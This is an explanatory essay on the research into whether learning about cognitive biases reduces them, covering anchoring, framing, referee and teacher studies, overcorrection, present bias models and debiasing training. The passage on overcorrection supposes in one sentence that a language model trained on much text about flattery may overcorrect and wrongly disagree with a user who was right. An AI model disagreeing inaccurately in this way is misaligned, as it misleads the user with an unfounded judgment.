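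*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports three more replications with 657 participants in total. They tested whether warnings and other factors change the strength of anchoring. The anchoring effects were robust, but the replications found no evidence that a warning changed either kind. The 2005 finding was most likely a chance result in a small sample. If warnings do help with self-generated anchors, the benefit is too small or too unreliable for these replications to detect.

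### Experts who already know about the bias

Experts who have taught or written about a bias have had more chance to absorb the information than a student reading a warning for the first time, so they should be better able to correct it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on professional philosophers with two kinds of moral problem that many of them knew well.

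One was the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by doing something that kills one. People's judgments about one version can depend on which version they considered before it, which is called an order effect. The other was a choice between a safe program and a gamble to fight a deadly disease. People tend to prefer the safe program when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

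Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the philosophers showed both effects and were no less prone to them than other academics. The effects were no smaller among participants who were made to wait before answering and encouraged to think about other versions of the problem and other ways of describing it. Philosophers who were familiar with the problems, or who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, did no better than the rest.

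This tested familiarity with framing effects, which is different from being warned that the next question may contain one. Philosophers were also not randomly assigned to have more or less knowledge, so other differences between them could have hidden a benefit. The request to reflect is better evidence, because reflecting is roughly what someone who knew about framing would want to do, and the request made no detectable difference.

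A philosopher who has read only the version about lives saved can imagine the version about deaths, but she cannot read it as someone new to the problem would, because she already has an opinion. She may well decide that she would have chosen the same program under either description.

### Evidence about one's own group

Most laboratory warnings describe a tendency people have in general. Some researchers have studied people who learned about a measured bias in their own profession, university or themselves. The results are more encouraging, although it is harder to tell why people changed.

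Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers examined National Basketball Association records from 1991 to 2002 and found that players received more personal fouls when referees of another race officiated, according to Brookings' summary of the research. News organizations covered the finding widely in May 2007. One of these studies, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018), compared games from before and after the coverage. It found that the bias had continued after the original data ended, until May 2007, and then disappeared. In a 2012 conference abstract, the same researchers reported that the bias was absent for the four years after the coverage.

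The bias continued before May 2007, so a slow decline in prejudice is a less likely explanation for the drop. But no group of referees missed the news, so the researchers had no comparison group for the seasons that followed. Something else may have changed at about the same time, or part of the drop may have been chance.

Even if the publicity caused the change, awareness of the bias may not have been the reason. Referees who read the coverage also learned that economists and journalists were counting their calls by race, and they might have changed their behavior to protect their reputations or jobs. NBA referees already had strong incentives to be fair, as Brookings points out, and those incentives had not removed the bias. But the coverage may have given them a new incentive, since anyone could now check their calls for racial bias.

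The players may also have changed their behavior. A player who had read that referees of another race would call more fouls on him could have defended more cautiously in games they officiated. The gap in fouls would then have shrunk even if the referees had judged every collision as before.

Pope and colleagues became more cautious in their explanation of the change. In their 2013 working paper, they said it was most likely that individual referees had changed their decisions once they became aware of their biases. The 2018 version lists several possible mechanisms, including voluntary changes by referees and adjustments by players. Its title still attributes the change to awareness, but the researchers observed the effect of publicity.

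Referees also had little chance to correct individual calls deliberately. They decide in a moment whether a collision was a foul, and they could not learn from news stories which of their calls had been biased. Some may have become a little slower to penalize players of another race, which would remove the average bias even if it also led them to miss fouls.

Reputation is a less obvious explanation when people receive the information privately. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024) studied teachers in Italian schools, who gave immigrant students lower grades than native students of comparable ability. The teachers took an implicit association test, in which pairing immigrant names with unfavorable words faster than with favorable ones indicates a stereotype. Some teachers learned their scores before they assigned grades, and others only afterwards. The grade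 gap was smaller among those who learned their scores before grading.

The researchers decided when each teacher received the score, so they could rule out a general change in schools as the explanation. Public embarrassment also seems unlikely, since each teacher received the score individually. But the teachers knew that researchers were interested in how they treated immigrants, and receiving the score just before grading would have reminded them. They could then have felt observed even if they did not believe they were biased.

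In a second experiment, Alesina and colleagues compared telling teachers their own scores with giving them a general message about stereotypes. The two had similar effects on average, but the teachers with the strongest negative stereotypes changed their grading only when they learned their own scores. This fits the research on the bias blind spot, since a teacher can accept a general message but assume it applies only to her colleagues, which is harder to do with her own score.

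The score measured how quickly a teacher made certain associations, not how biased her grades were, and a teacher with a strong association may still grade fairly. To learn the size of her grading bias, she would have needed to compare her grades with an independent measure of the students' work. A teacher who responded by raising every immigrant student's grade would have helped to close the gap, but would also have given some students more than their work deserved.

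Boring and Philippe (2021), in *Reducing Discrimination in the Field*, came closer to separating the effect of information from the effect of an appeal to be fair. They studied a French university where students' earlier evaluations of their teachers had shown a bias against women. Some students received an email asking them not to discriminate. Others received the same request along with evidence of the bias at their university. The request alone had no detectable effect. The email with the evidence reduced the bias, mainly because male students gave female teachers higher scores.

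If students had changed only because they knew that the university cared about discrimination, the appeal should have worked too, so the evidence itself is a more likely cause. But unlike the appeal, the evidence also showed students that someone was analyzing the evaluations by gender. A student may have scored differently because he thought a biased score would show up in next year's analysis, even if nobody could trace it to him.

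These studies differ from the laboratory experiments in several ways, any of which could explain why the information had more effect. The evidence concerned the participants or a group they belonged to, so it was harder to dismiss as other people's problem. Most people would also be ashamed of these biases. Few people mind hearing that they overrate their knowledge of trivia, but a teacher who learns that she may be marking down immigrant children has a moral reason to change. Wanting to be accurate did not help the students whom Wilson and colleagues offered a restaurant dinner, but wanting not to be racist may be a stronger motive. Someone with that motive also has some idea whom to treat differently.

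A bias may be easier to correct when people still have something to check their judgment against. A teacher who wants to correct a bias against immigrants knows which grades to reconsider and in which direction, so she can recheck those students' work or at least hesitate before marking it down. Fischhoff's volunteers also knew the direction of their bias, but to check an answer they would have had to recover what they thought before they saw the solution. Students who had copied an ID number could try to recall what they knew about local physicians, but they knew little.

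### The G.I. Joe fallacy

In the 1980s, episodes of the American cartoon *G.I. Joe* ended with a safety lesson for children and the slogan "knowing is half the battle". The psychologist Laurie Santos uses the term "G.I. Joe fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing about a bias is enough to overcome it. In her teaching video *Cognitive Biases*, she describes the fallacy as the tendency of biases to persist even when we should know better. Her 2021 working paper with Ariella Kristal, quoted in the blog post *The Cognitive Bias Paradox*, is worded more carefully: "Knowing about one's biases does not always allow one to overcome those biases".

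Fischhoff's experiment alone is enough to show that telling people about a bias does not always reduce it, but it is more useful to know which biases respond to knowledge. Kristal and Santos divide the cases where knowledge fails to help into two kinds. Some biases are encapsulated, which means that a person's explicit knowledge cannot affect the process that produces them. The standard comparison is an optical illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. Other failures are attentional. The knowledge could change the judgment, but the person does not have it in mind at the time.

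Inattention does not explain the laboratory results well. Fischhoff's volunteers read about the bias just before answering the questions. Wilson and colleagues gave the same warning to some students before the ID number and to others just before the estimate, and found no reliable difference. If these failures belong to one of the two kinds, hindsight bias and anchoring should count as encapsulated.

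But an encapsulated bias does not have to control the final answer. Someone who has measured the two lines with a ruler can say they are equal, even though they still look unequal to her. The students who lowered their estimates after the warning were attempting the same kind of correction, but they had no measurement to guide them and did not adjust enough. A warning may therefore fail because it cannot change the first impression, or because the person, even when paying full attention, has no way of measuring how wrong that impression is.

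The attentional explanation fits the teachers and students in the field studies better, because they had time to think and could recall the information while choosing a grade or a score. But their behavior also fits an account in which the first impression stays biased and the person compensates for it. A teacher may still think less of an immigrant student's essay than she should, but raise the grade because she remembers her own test score. The average bias in her grades would shrink under either explanation.

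The referees are harder to classify. They make decisions too quickly for much deliberate correction, which suggests that knowing about the bias should have had little effect on them. If awareness did remove the bias, it must have changed their habits over many games, or they must have kept the news coverage in mind for years. The division would be easier to defend if the players had adjusted, or if the referees had responded to public scrutiny, because neither explanation requires knowledge to have changed a split-second judgment.

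The distinction between attentional and encapsulated biases also risks being circular. If researchers call a bias attentional because information reduced it, and encapsulated because information did not, the labels explain nothing. They are useful only if they let researchers predict which warnings will work. Epley and Gilovich predicted that warnings would reduce the effect of self-generated anchors but not supplied ones, and larger replications did not confirm this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are also harder to explain as a failure of attention, because many of the philosophers they tested knew about framing and had time to think about other descriptions of the case, yet the effect remained.

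A more direct test would give everyone the same evidence about a bias, then remind a random half of them about it when they make a judgment. If the reminder reduced the bias, inattention would be part of the problem. If it didn't, people would probably need something other than a better-timed warning, such as a way to check their first impression.

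## When does knowing about a bias make things worse?

Most warnings that psychologists have tested changed people's judgments too little or not at all, which does no harm. But people can also respond to learning about a bias in harmful ways. They can correct for an influence that never affected them, or keep a stereotype in mind by trying to suppress it. They can take "everyone is biased" as permission to be biased, or apply what they have learned only to people they disagree with. In some situations, an agent that fully understands its own bias makes worse choices than one that is unaware of it.

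### Correcting a bias that isn't there

In the 1990s the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed the flexible correction model, which describes how people try to remove a bias from a judgment. According to the model, people correct for the bias they believe they have, using their own theory of its direction and size.

Suppose someone rates Chicago's weather just after thinking about Hawaii. She will raise her rating if she believes the comparison makes Chicago seem worse, but lower it if she believes the pleasant thoughts of Hawaii make Chicago seem better. Two people under the same influence can therefore correct in opposite directions, and at least one of them will make her rating less accurate. Petty and colleagues cite experiments by Wegener and Petty from 1993 and 1995 in which the direction and size of people's corrections matched their beliefs about how they had been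 influenced.

In the 1998 paper, Petty and colleagues tested the model on 120 students at Ohio State University. The students read an interview with a college official who had once worked at the University of Michigan, Ohio State's rival. In one version he praised Ohio State's students, and in the other he called them less mature than Michigan's. The students then read his speech proposing that seniors pass a set of exams before graduating. Just before they gave their opinion of the exams, half read an instruction not to let "non-speech factors", such as their opinion of the speaker, influence their ratings.

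Without this instruction, students were somewhat more favorable to the exams when the likable speaker proposed them. With it, the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly, mainly because students who had read the unpleasant interview became more favorable. These students did not become more sensitive to the strength of the speaker's arguments. They apparently just adjusted their opinion of the exams to make up for disliking the speaker, rather than weighing the speech more carefully.

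That correction was about the right size. The second experiment added a condition in which there was almost nothing to correct. All 56 students read strong arguments. Half had little reason or opportunity to think about them, because the exams were ten years away and they had to keep a seven-digit number in mind. The other half read that the exams might start the following year, and had to remember only one digit. The table shows their average opinion of the exams, on a scale from −16 to 16.

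| Students | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted, no instruction | 12.14 | 6.00 |
| Attentive, no instruction | 9.00 | 8.43 |
| Both groups together, no instruction | 10.57 | 7.21 |
| Both groups together, told to ignore their feelings about the speaker | 9.29 | 11.64 |

The speaker's manner made a difference of about six points among the distracted students and about half a point among the attentive ones, presumably because the attentive students had formed their opinion from the arguments. But the instruction had much the same effect on both groups. The attentive students therefore corrected for a bias they hardly had, and the dislikable speaker persuaded them more than the likable one did.

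The experiment had only about seven students in each condition, so it shows that people can correct for an absent bias, but not how often they do. The difference between the attentive and distracted students was only marginally reliable. The experiment also did not measure what the students believed about the speaker's influence, so the role of their theories is an inference. Baker (2019) makes a similar complaint in *The log in my eye*, that psychologists studying political bias have rarely measured these theories directly despite their supposed importance.

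Midway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team for the second year in a row. Petty and colleagues separately analyzed the students who took part after the game. Those students said they had made little effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, whether or not they had read the instruction, and the instruction had no effect on their opinions. The researchers suspect that people may not correct for a dislike that is strong and feels justified, which would mean that the people with the most bias to correct may be the least likely to try.

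The flexible correction model may also explain why the students who copied an ID number adjusted too little while these students adjusted too much. Most people believe they go easy on those they like, but hardly anyone believes an arbitrary number can double an estimate. If so, a warning about a familiar bias is more likely to cause overcorrection than a warning about an obscure one. A language model trained on a lot of text about flattery may also overcorrect, and disagree with a user who was right.

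### Trying not to think it

Someone who learns that she stereotypes people may try to keep the stereotypes out of her mind. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that this can backfire. In his theory of ironic processes, a person suppresses a thought by deliberately looking for something else to think about. She also keeps checking, without meaning to, whether the unwanted thought has come back, and this checking keeps the thought easy to recall. When she is tired or distracted, or stops trying, the deliberate search weakens before the checking does. The thought may then come to mind more often than if she had never suppressed it.

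In 1994, Neil Macrae and colleagues tested whether suppressing a stereotype makes it stronger later. They showed students a photograph of a skinhead and asked them to describe a typical day in his life. The students who were told to avoid stereotypes wrote less stereotyped descriptions than the others. All the students then described a second skinhead without that instruction, and those who had suppressed their stereotypes the first time now wrote the more stereotyped descriptions. In a further experiment, students who had done the suppression task also sat farther from a chair they thought a skinhead was using.

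Several other research groups have since reported a rebound in how participants judge people, what they remember about them, and how quickly they recognize words linked to the stereotype. *Suppressing Stereotypes of the Poor* (Kennedy, 2009) presents rebound as a general finding and adds that the thoughts that return can be positive as well as negative. The psychologist Patricia Devine and her co-authors accept that rebound occurs under some circumstances, but argue that it probably depends on how prejudiced the person is and what she is trying to do at the time. These reports give the finding much more support than a single experiment would. But published successes do not show how many attempts failed, so it is hard to say how large or common the effect is.

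Also, rebound results from suppression, and people who know about a bias do not have to suppress anything. The students in Macrae's study tried to avoid stereotypes because the researchers told them to. A teacher can recheck her grades without suppressing the stereotype, and thinking about it as she does might even help her.

### Learning that everyone does it

In *Condoning stereotyping*, Duguid and Thomas-Hunt (2015) suspected that campaigns to raise awareness of stereotyping might encourage it by making it seem normal. In four studies, people who read that stereotyping is common expressed more stereotypes than people who read that it is rare.

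A different message had the opposite effect. Men who read that everyone tries to overcome their stereotypes behaved more fairly than men who read nothing on the subject, according to the British Psychological Society's account of the research. In both cases, people seem to have shifted their behavior toward what they thought others were doing.

Duguid and Thomas-Hunt found the effect repeatedly, but independent replications of their studies are hard to find. In the field studies, news of a widespread bias seems to have reduced bias among the French students and Italian teachers rather than encouraging it. But the French email included a request not to discriminate, so students learned what the university expected as well as what others had done. The harm may therefore come from presenting a bias as ordinary behavior, with no sign that anyone objects to it. Nobody appears to have tested that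 explanation by sending the same evidence with and without the objection.

### Using the knowledge only on other people

In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, an April 2007 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who learn about biases gain objections to whatever they already wanted to reject. He recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this skepticism evenly, including to herself. She replied that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time.

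Yudkowsky also describes a man who had learned about overconfidence, announced that experts' predictions could not be trusted, and then made an elaborate and highly questionable prediction of his own. Yudkowsky later told someone, possibly the same man, that clever people are good at arguing away evidence they dislike. The next time they disagreed, that person accused Yudkowsky of being a "sophisticated arguer" without identifying anything wrong with his argument. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that works equally well against any claim, true or false, and so is no evidence that the claim is false.

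People can misuse any knowledge this way. An investor who wants to believe that share prices will rise can use what he knows about the economy to explain away bad news. But knowledge about bias may be unusually easy to misuse. In *[SEQ RERUN] Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that reopened discussion of the essay, one reader said he could think of several plausible biases to accuse any opponent of, and that the accusations would probably undermine the opponent in other people's eyes even if they were false. He struggled to imagine doing the same with his knowledge of mathematics. Someone can point out the error in a bad mathematical objection, but an accusation of bias is about the opponent's mind, which other people can't observe directly.

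Yudkowsky supports his argument with Taber and Lodge's 2006 paper *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, which reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students. Taber and Lodge presented arguments about gun control and affirmative action, asked the students to be objective, and told them they would have to explain the controversy to others. In one task, students chose eight arguments to read from 16, each labeled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party. The most politically knowledgeable third of the students took 70 to 75% of their arguments from their own side.

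In another task, the students rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. They tended to spend longer on arguments they disagreed with. When the researchers asked some of them to list their thoughts, these students mostly objected to the arguments they disagreed with and mostly supported the others. The knowledgeable students did this more. The table shows how strongly students' existing opinion of a policy predicted which side's arguments they rated as stronger. Zero means no relation, and 1 would mean that going from complete opposition to complete support moved the rating across the whole scale.

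| Issue and experiment | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Gun control, first | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Affirmative action, second | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gun control, second | 0.10 | 0.48 |

In three of the four comparisons, the knowledgeable students' ratings followed their opinions more closely. On gun control, there was no such difference in the first experiment and only a marginally reliable one in the second. Each figure comes from just 17 to 24 students.

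Taber and Lodge also found that reading a balanced set of arguments made opinions more extreme. After students rated arguments about affirmative action, the opinions of the most knowledgeable were about 27% more extreme than before, and those of the least knowledgeable about 20% more extreme. Several earlier teams had compared opinions before and after and found no such polarization. Taber and Lodge attribute those results to dull arguments and crude measures of opinion. They may be right, but the effect may also be fragile.

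Even the closer fit between opinions and ratings is not necessarily an error. Taber and Lodge point out that someone who has thought carefully about gun control has some reason to trust her conclusion over a lobby group's latest argument. They think this defense fails when people distort or avoid evidence so that it always supports what they already believed.

The larger problem for Yudkowsky's argument is that the experiments measured knowledge of politics. The quiz asked, for example, what share of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. Nobody taught the students about bias or asked what they knew about it. The politically knowledgeable students may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as caring more about winning arguments.

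The anchoring experiment by Wilson and colleagues comes closer to what Yudkowsky describes, because the warnings changed students' views of other people's bias but not of their own. The students applied their knowledge of the bias unevenly, though this didn't measurably worsen anyone's estimate. Researchers could test for the harm directly by teaching a random half of a group about biases and checking whether those people became quicker to dismiss good arguments from the other side.

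As a remedy, Yudkowsky tries never to mention overconfidence until he has explained how people use such ideas against their opponents. He offers no evidence that this works, and he reports that an acquaintance had already turned that warning into a new accusation.

### When accurate self-knowledge hurts

In all these cases, people misjudge a bias or misuse what they know about it. But *Doing It Now or Later*, a 1999 paper by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, describes a case in which an agent knows the exact size of its bias, reasons without error, and still does worse than an agent that doesn't know about its bias.

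The bias is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. In February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 arrives, most people are tempted to put it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin model this by multiplying every later cost and benefit by a number β between 0 and 1:

value of a plan today = today's payoff + β × (sum of all later payoffs)

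The full model also includes ordinary discounting, but the examples leave it out. If β is one half, eight hours of work in two weeks feel like four, which is less than the seven hours required today, so the agent waits. An agent without present bias has a β of 1 and starts work today.

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two agents with the same degree of present bias (β). The "naive" agent believes its bias will be gone by next week. The "sophisticated" agent knows it will be just as biased then. They feel today's temptation equally strongly and differ only in how they expect to behave later.

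Suppose each agent has a coupon for one film. On four successive Saturdays, the local cinema shows a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and an even better one, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. An agent without present bias would wait for the last one. With β at one half, each agent goes as soon as it values going now at least as much as waiting.

| Saturday | Value of going now | Value of waiting, naive agent | Value of waiting, sophisticated agent |
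|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | – | – |

The naive agent always expects to wait for the film worth 13, which it values at 6.5 in any earlier week. That is more than either of the first two films is worth, so it skips them. On the third Saturday it gives in and sees the film worth 8.

The sophisticated agent works backward from the last Saturday, a method called backward induction. If it still has the coupon on the third Saturday, it will go, because that film is worth 8 and waiting for the last one feels like 6.5. On the second Saturday, waiting therefore means seeing the film worth 8, which feels like 4, so it would go then and take the 5. On the first Saturday, waiting means seeing only the film worth 5, which feels like 2.5. The mediocre film is worth 3, so it goes at once. The agent sees the worst of the four films because it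 correctly predicts that it would give in later if it waited.

Now suppose that the agents can go to the cinema every week but must give up one Saturday to write a report for work. The reward for the report is the same whenever they write it, so only the film they miss matters. An agent without present bias would write it on the first Saturday. A biased agent writes it as soon as missing that week's film is no worse than the loss it expects from waiting.

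| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, naive agent | Cost of waiting, sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | – | – |

Each week, the naive agent plans to write the report the following Saturday. Missing next week's film always feels like a smaller loss than missing today's, so the agent keeps postponing until the last Saturday and misses the film worth 13.

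The sophisticated agent again reasons backward from the last Saturday. On the third Saturday it would put the report off, because a loss of 8 now feels worse than a later loss that feels like 6.5. It therefore knows on the second Saturday that waiting means missing the last film. That loss feels like 6.5, which is more than the 5 it would lose by writing the report that day, so it writes the report then. Because it foresees this, it can safely take the first Saturday off, and it loses 5 compared with the naive agent's 13.

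In both examples, the sophisticated agent's knowledge makes it more pessimistic about waiting, so it acts sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in their model it never acts later than the naive agent. Acting sooner helps when the cost comes first, because present bias makes people act too late, but it usually makes things worse when the reward comes first, because the bias already makes them act too early. Even then, pessimism can help if it leads the agent to settle for a modest treat early and so avoid a very tempting one with a large delayed cost.

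Even a small bias can cause large losses in this way. Suppose β is 0.9, and a reward worth 100 grows by 10% a week for 20 weeks, until it is worth about 612. The naive agent waits until the second-to-last week and takes about 556. The sophisticated agent knows that it would take the reward in week 19, so it would take it in week 18 instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, so it takes 100 in the first week, because 110 a week later feels like only 99. The naive agent avoids this reasoning because it wrongly believes it will wait until the last week. For unpleasant tasks the reverse is true, and only the naive agent can lose heavily from a small bias.

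A sophisticated agent can also guard against its own bias too much. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has a weekend to write a paper and would do best to write it on Saturday. She foresees that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse paper on Friday night. An observer might conclude that she had no tendency to procrastinate. She still does much better than a naive person, who writes the paper on Sunday and so misses the game that he most wanted to watch.

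These results come from a model, and real people probably fall between its two types. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that people partly foresee their own weakness, since a naive person would see no need for them. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow.

In the film example, the sophisticated agent can predict its later choices but can't control them. If it could commit on the first Saturday to seeing the Johnny Depp film, it would, because even with its bias it values that film at 6.5 and the mediocre one at 3. The naive agent would see no need to commit, since it expects to wait anyway.

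## What do people need besides being told?

O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated agent knows the exact size of its bias, but it still needs a way to commit itself to waiting for the better film. People who learn about a bias in their judgment may also need a method for correcting it. Psychologists have tried giving them a strategy for questioning their first impression, practice using it, and feedback on their mistakes.

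### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with what they currently believe. If so, someone who tries hard to be fair may still think only about the side she already favors, and would do better to ask herself how the opposite could be true.

Lord and colleagues tested this on about 150 people in two experiments. One examined how people evaluate new evidence on a social issue, and the other examined how they test an impression of someone's personality. According to the review in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019), asking people to weigh the evidence "in a fair and impartial manner" did not reduce their bias. According to *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein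 and Issacharoff, 1997), asking them to consider the opposite eliminated the bias in both experiments.

Telling someone to be fair gives her a goal but no method, and if she believes she is already fair, she has no reason to do anything differently. But she can list reasons why she might be wrong even if she doubts she is biased. She also doesn't have to guess the size of her bias, as the lawyer did when she took points off her forecast. The reasons may still move her judgment too little or too far, but they are evidence about the case, which is easier to assess than an influence she cannot observe.

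The strategy has also helped with biases that warnings failed to reduce. Babcock and her coauthors describe an experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) in which people showed less hindsight bias after giving reasons why other events could have occurred. In his long warning, Fischhoff had already suggested thinking about how the wrong answer might have made sense, but his volunteers could read that suggestion and move on. People in the later experiment had to come up with the reasons themselves. This seems the most likely explanation for the different results, though the experiments probably differed in other ways too.

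Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the strategy to anchoring. They had experts list arguments against an anchor, to offset the supporting facts that the anchor brings to mind. This reduced the anchor's influence on the experts' estimates. The strategy may help less when people know little about the question, like the students who had copied an ID number.

### Litigants and their lawyers

Babcock and her coauthors tested a version of the strategy on 98 business students, who negotiated in pairs. One student in each pair played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 after an accident involving a motorcycle and a car, and the other played the defendant. Both read 27 pages of evidence and predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they didn't settle, the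 plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560.

In earlier experiments of this kind, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. This time, the researchers gave about half of the pairs a short note before the negotiation. In it, they explained that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling, and they asked each student to list the weaknesses in his or her case.

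| Result | No note (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The students who received no note still made predictions that favored their own side, even though the researchers rewarded predictions close to the judge's award.

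In an earlier experiment, first reported in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), researchers told litigants about the bias without asking them to list anything. This did not change the size of the bias or how often pairs settled. The informed litigants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune, and any adjustment they made was for their opponents' bias.

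The comparison is an imperfect test of knowledge against strategy because the two results come from different experiments, and the students who were asked for weaknesses also got a description of the bias in the same note. But since the description alone had no effect in the earlier experiment, the improvement probably came from making the list. The description may still have persuaded some students to take the task seriously.

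The list removed most of the average bias, but it did not bring the two sides' predictions closer together overall. The published standard errors imply that the gap between plaintiff and defendant varied more from pair to pair among the students who made lists. If we ignore which side predicted the larger award, the typical disagreement was about $29,000 in both groups (measured as the root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large gaps). But in the group that made lists, the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to predict the larger award. When the defendant predicts the larger award, the pair settles easily, because the defendant is willing to pay more than the plaintiff expects to win in court. The students could therefore reach more agreements without making more accurate predictions.

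Asking law students to be neutral has not worked either. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 students take part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, most of them after reading about the case for half an hour or less. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued against it. In two of the six semesters, Spamann reminded a random half of the students, before they answered, that they had been advocates and asked for their opinion now as "a neutral, sober observer". He found no sign that this reduced the bias.

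Listing weaknesses has helped law students, but only with some judgments. Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 students from 12 American law schools to represent one side of an injury case, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their case. The list reduced the bias in their predictions of what a judge would award, but did not remove the bias in their opinions of a fair settlement. This may be because a weak witness or a missing document bears directly on what a judge will do, whereas a student can admit that her client might lose and still believe that the client deserves to win.

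Practicing lawyers may be harder to help. Stark and Milyavsky report that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried a similar exercise with lawyers working on real cases and could not reproduce the benefit. Those researchers suspected that lawyers with a real case at stake resist such exercises more than students in a simulation do.

*Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023) reports that 166 legal advisers also favored their own side. Advisers to the claimants expected awards 69% higher than advisers to the defendants did, and both groups found arguments for their own position 30% more convincing than those against it. Jeklic tried alerting advisers to the bias, having them consider the other side's perspective, and having them use dialectical bootstrapping, in which a person makes a second estimate assuming the first was wrong and averages the two. These interventions reduced the bias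 but did not eliminate it.

Jeklic's result may be closer to the business students' result than it appears. Only 23 pairs made lists, so the remaining gap of $4,676 is uncertain. The data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of about $16,600, which is three quarters of the gap among students who made no list. The experiment is good evidence that listing weaknesses reduced the bias, but not that listing eliminated it.

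### Training people to use a strategy unprompted

In these experiments, a researcher asked people to question their judgment just before they made it. A lawyer preparing a forecast has to remember to do so herself. Debiasing training is meant to give people strategies they will use without a reminder.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared two kinds of training in research funded by an American intelligence agency. Their first experiment, with 243 people, covered three biases:

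- the bias blind spot
- the fundamental attribution error
- confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes

The second experiment, with 238 people, covered three others:

- anchoring
- social projection, the assumption that other people think and feel as one does
- overreliance on representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case

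Some participants watched a 30-minute video that defined the biases, showed actors committing them and suggested ways to avoid them, such as considering alternative explanations. Others spent about an hour playing a detective game that taught the same strategies. Players had to make decisions likely to bring out the biases, such as how to test a suspicion. After each of the three levels, experts explained the biases, and players learned how biased their decisions had been. They then answered practice questions and received feedback on their answers.

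All participants took a test of the biases before the training and another immediately afterwards. Those who returned took a third test online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. The table shows how far their average bias had fallen from its original level.

| Experiment and training | Immediately afterwards | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First, game | 46% | 35% |
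| First, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second, video | 26% | 19% |

The researchers also tested whether people could recognize examples of the biases and tell them apart. Before training, average scores were between 35 and 39 out of 100. Immediately afterwards, people who had watched the video scored 69 in the first experiment and 74 in the second, while those who had played the game scored 59 and 63. People who watched the video therefore learned more about the biases, but those who played the game reduced their own bias more. At the later test, the two groups knew about the same amount. The players were still less biased in the first experiment, but only marginally in the second.

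The game's advantage over the video varied by bias. It was clear for social projection and for all three biases in the first experiment. But the video worked just as well for anchoring, and the game's small initial advantage for representativeness had disappeared after 12 weeks.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that personal feedback and practice made the game more effective than the video, but they ask for more research on the cause. The game also took twice as long and taught rules of logic, statistics and hypothesis testing, such as the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Any of these differences could have helped. The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from having taken a similar test before.

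Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, addressed part of this problem in an experiment with 277 people. Some watched the video, some played the game, and a third group watched on their own screens while another participant played. An untrained group took a five-minute break between the two tests.

The people who watched someone else play improved more than the untrained group, so the benefit didn't come just from taking the test twice. They heard the game's explanations and saw another player's mistakes and feedback, but they received no feedback on their own decisions. People can therefore learn part of what the game teaches without practicing themselves. Across their experiments, Yoon and colleagues found that watching another person could be as effective as receiving information directly.

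### Using the training elsewhere

People who do well on a test straight after training may simply have learned what the researchers want. It is harder to show that they use the training when nobody has mentioned bias. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) describes an experiment, first published in 2019, that tested for this with graduate business students.

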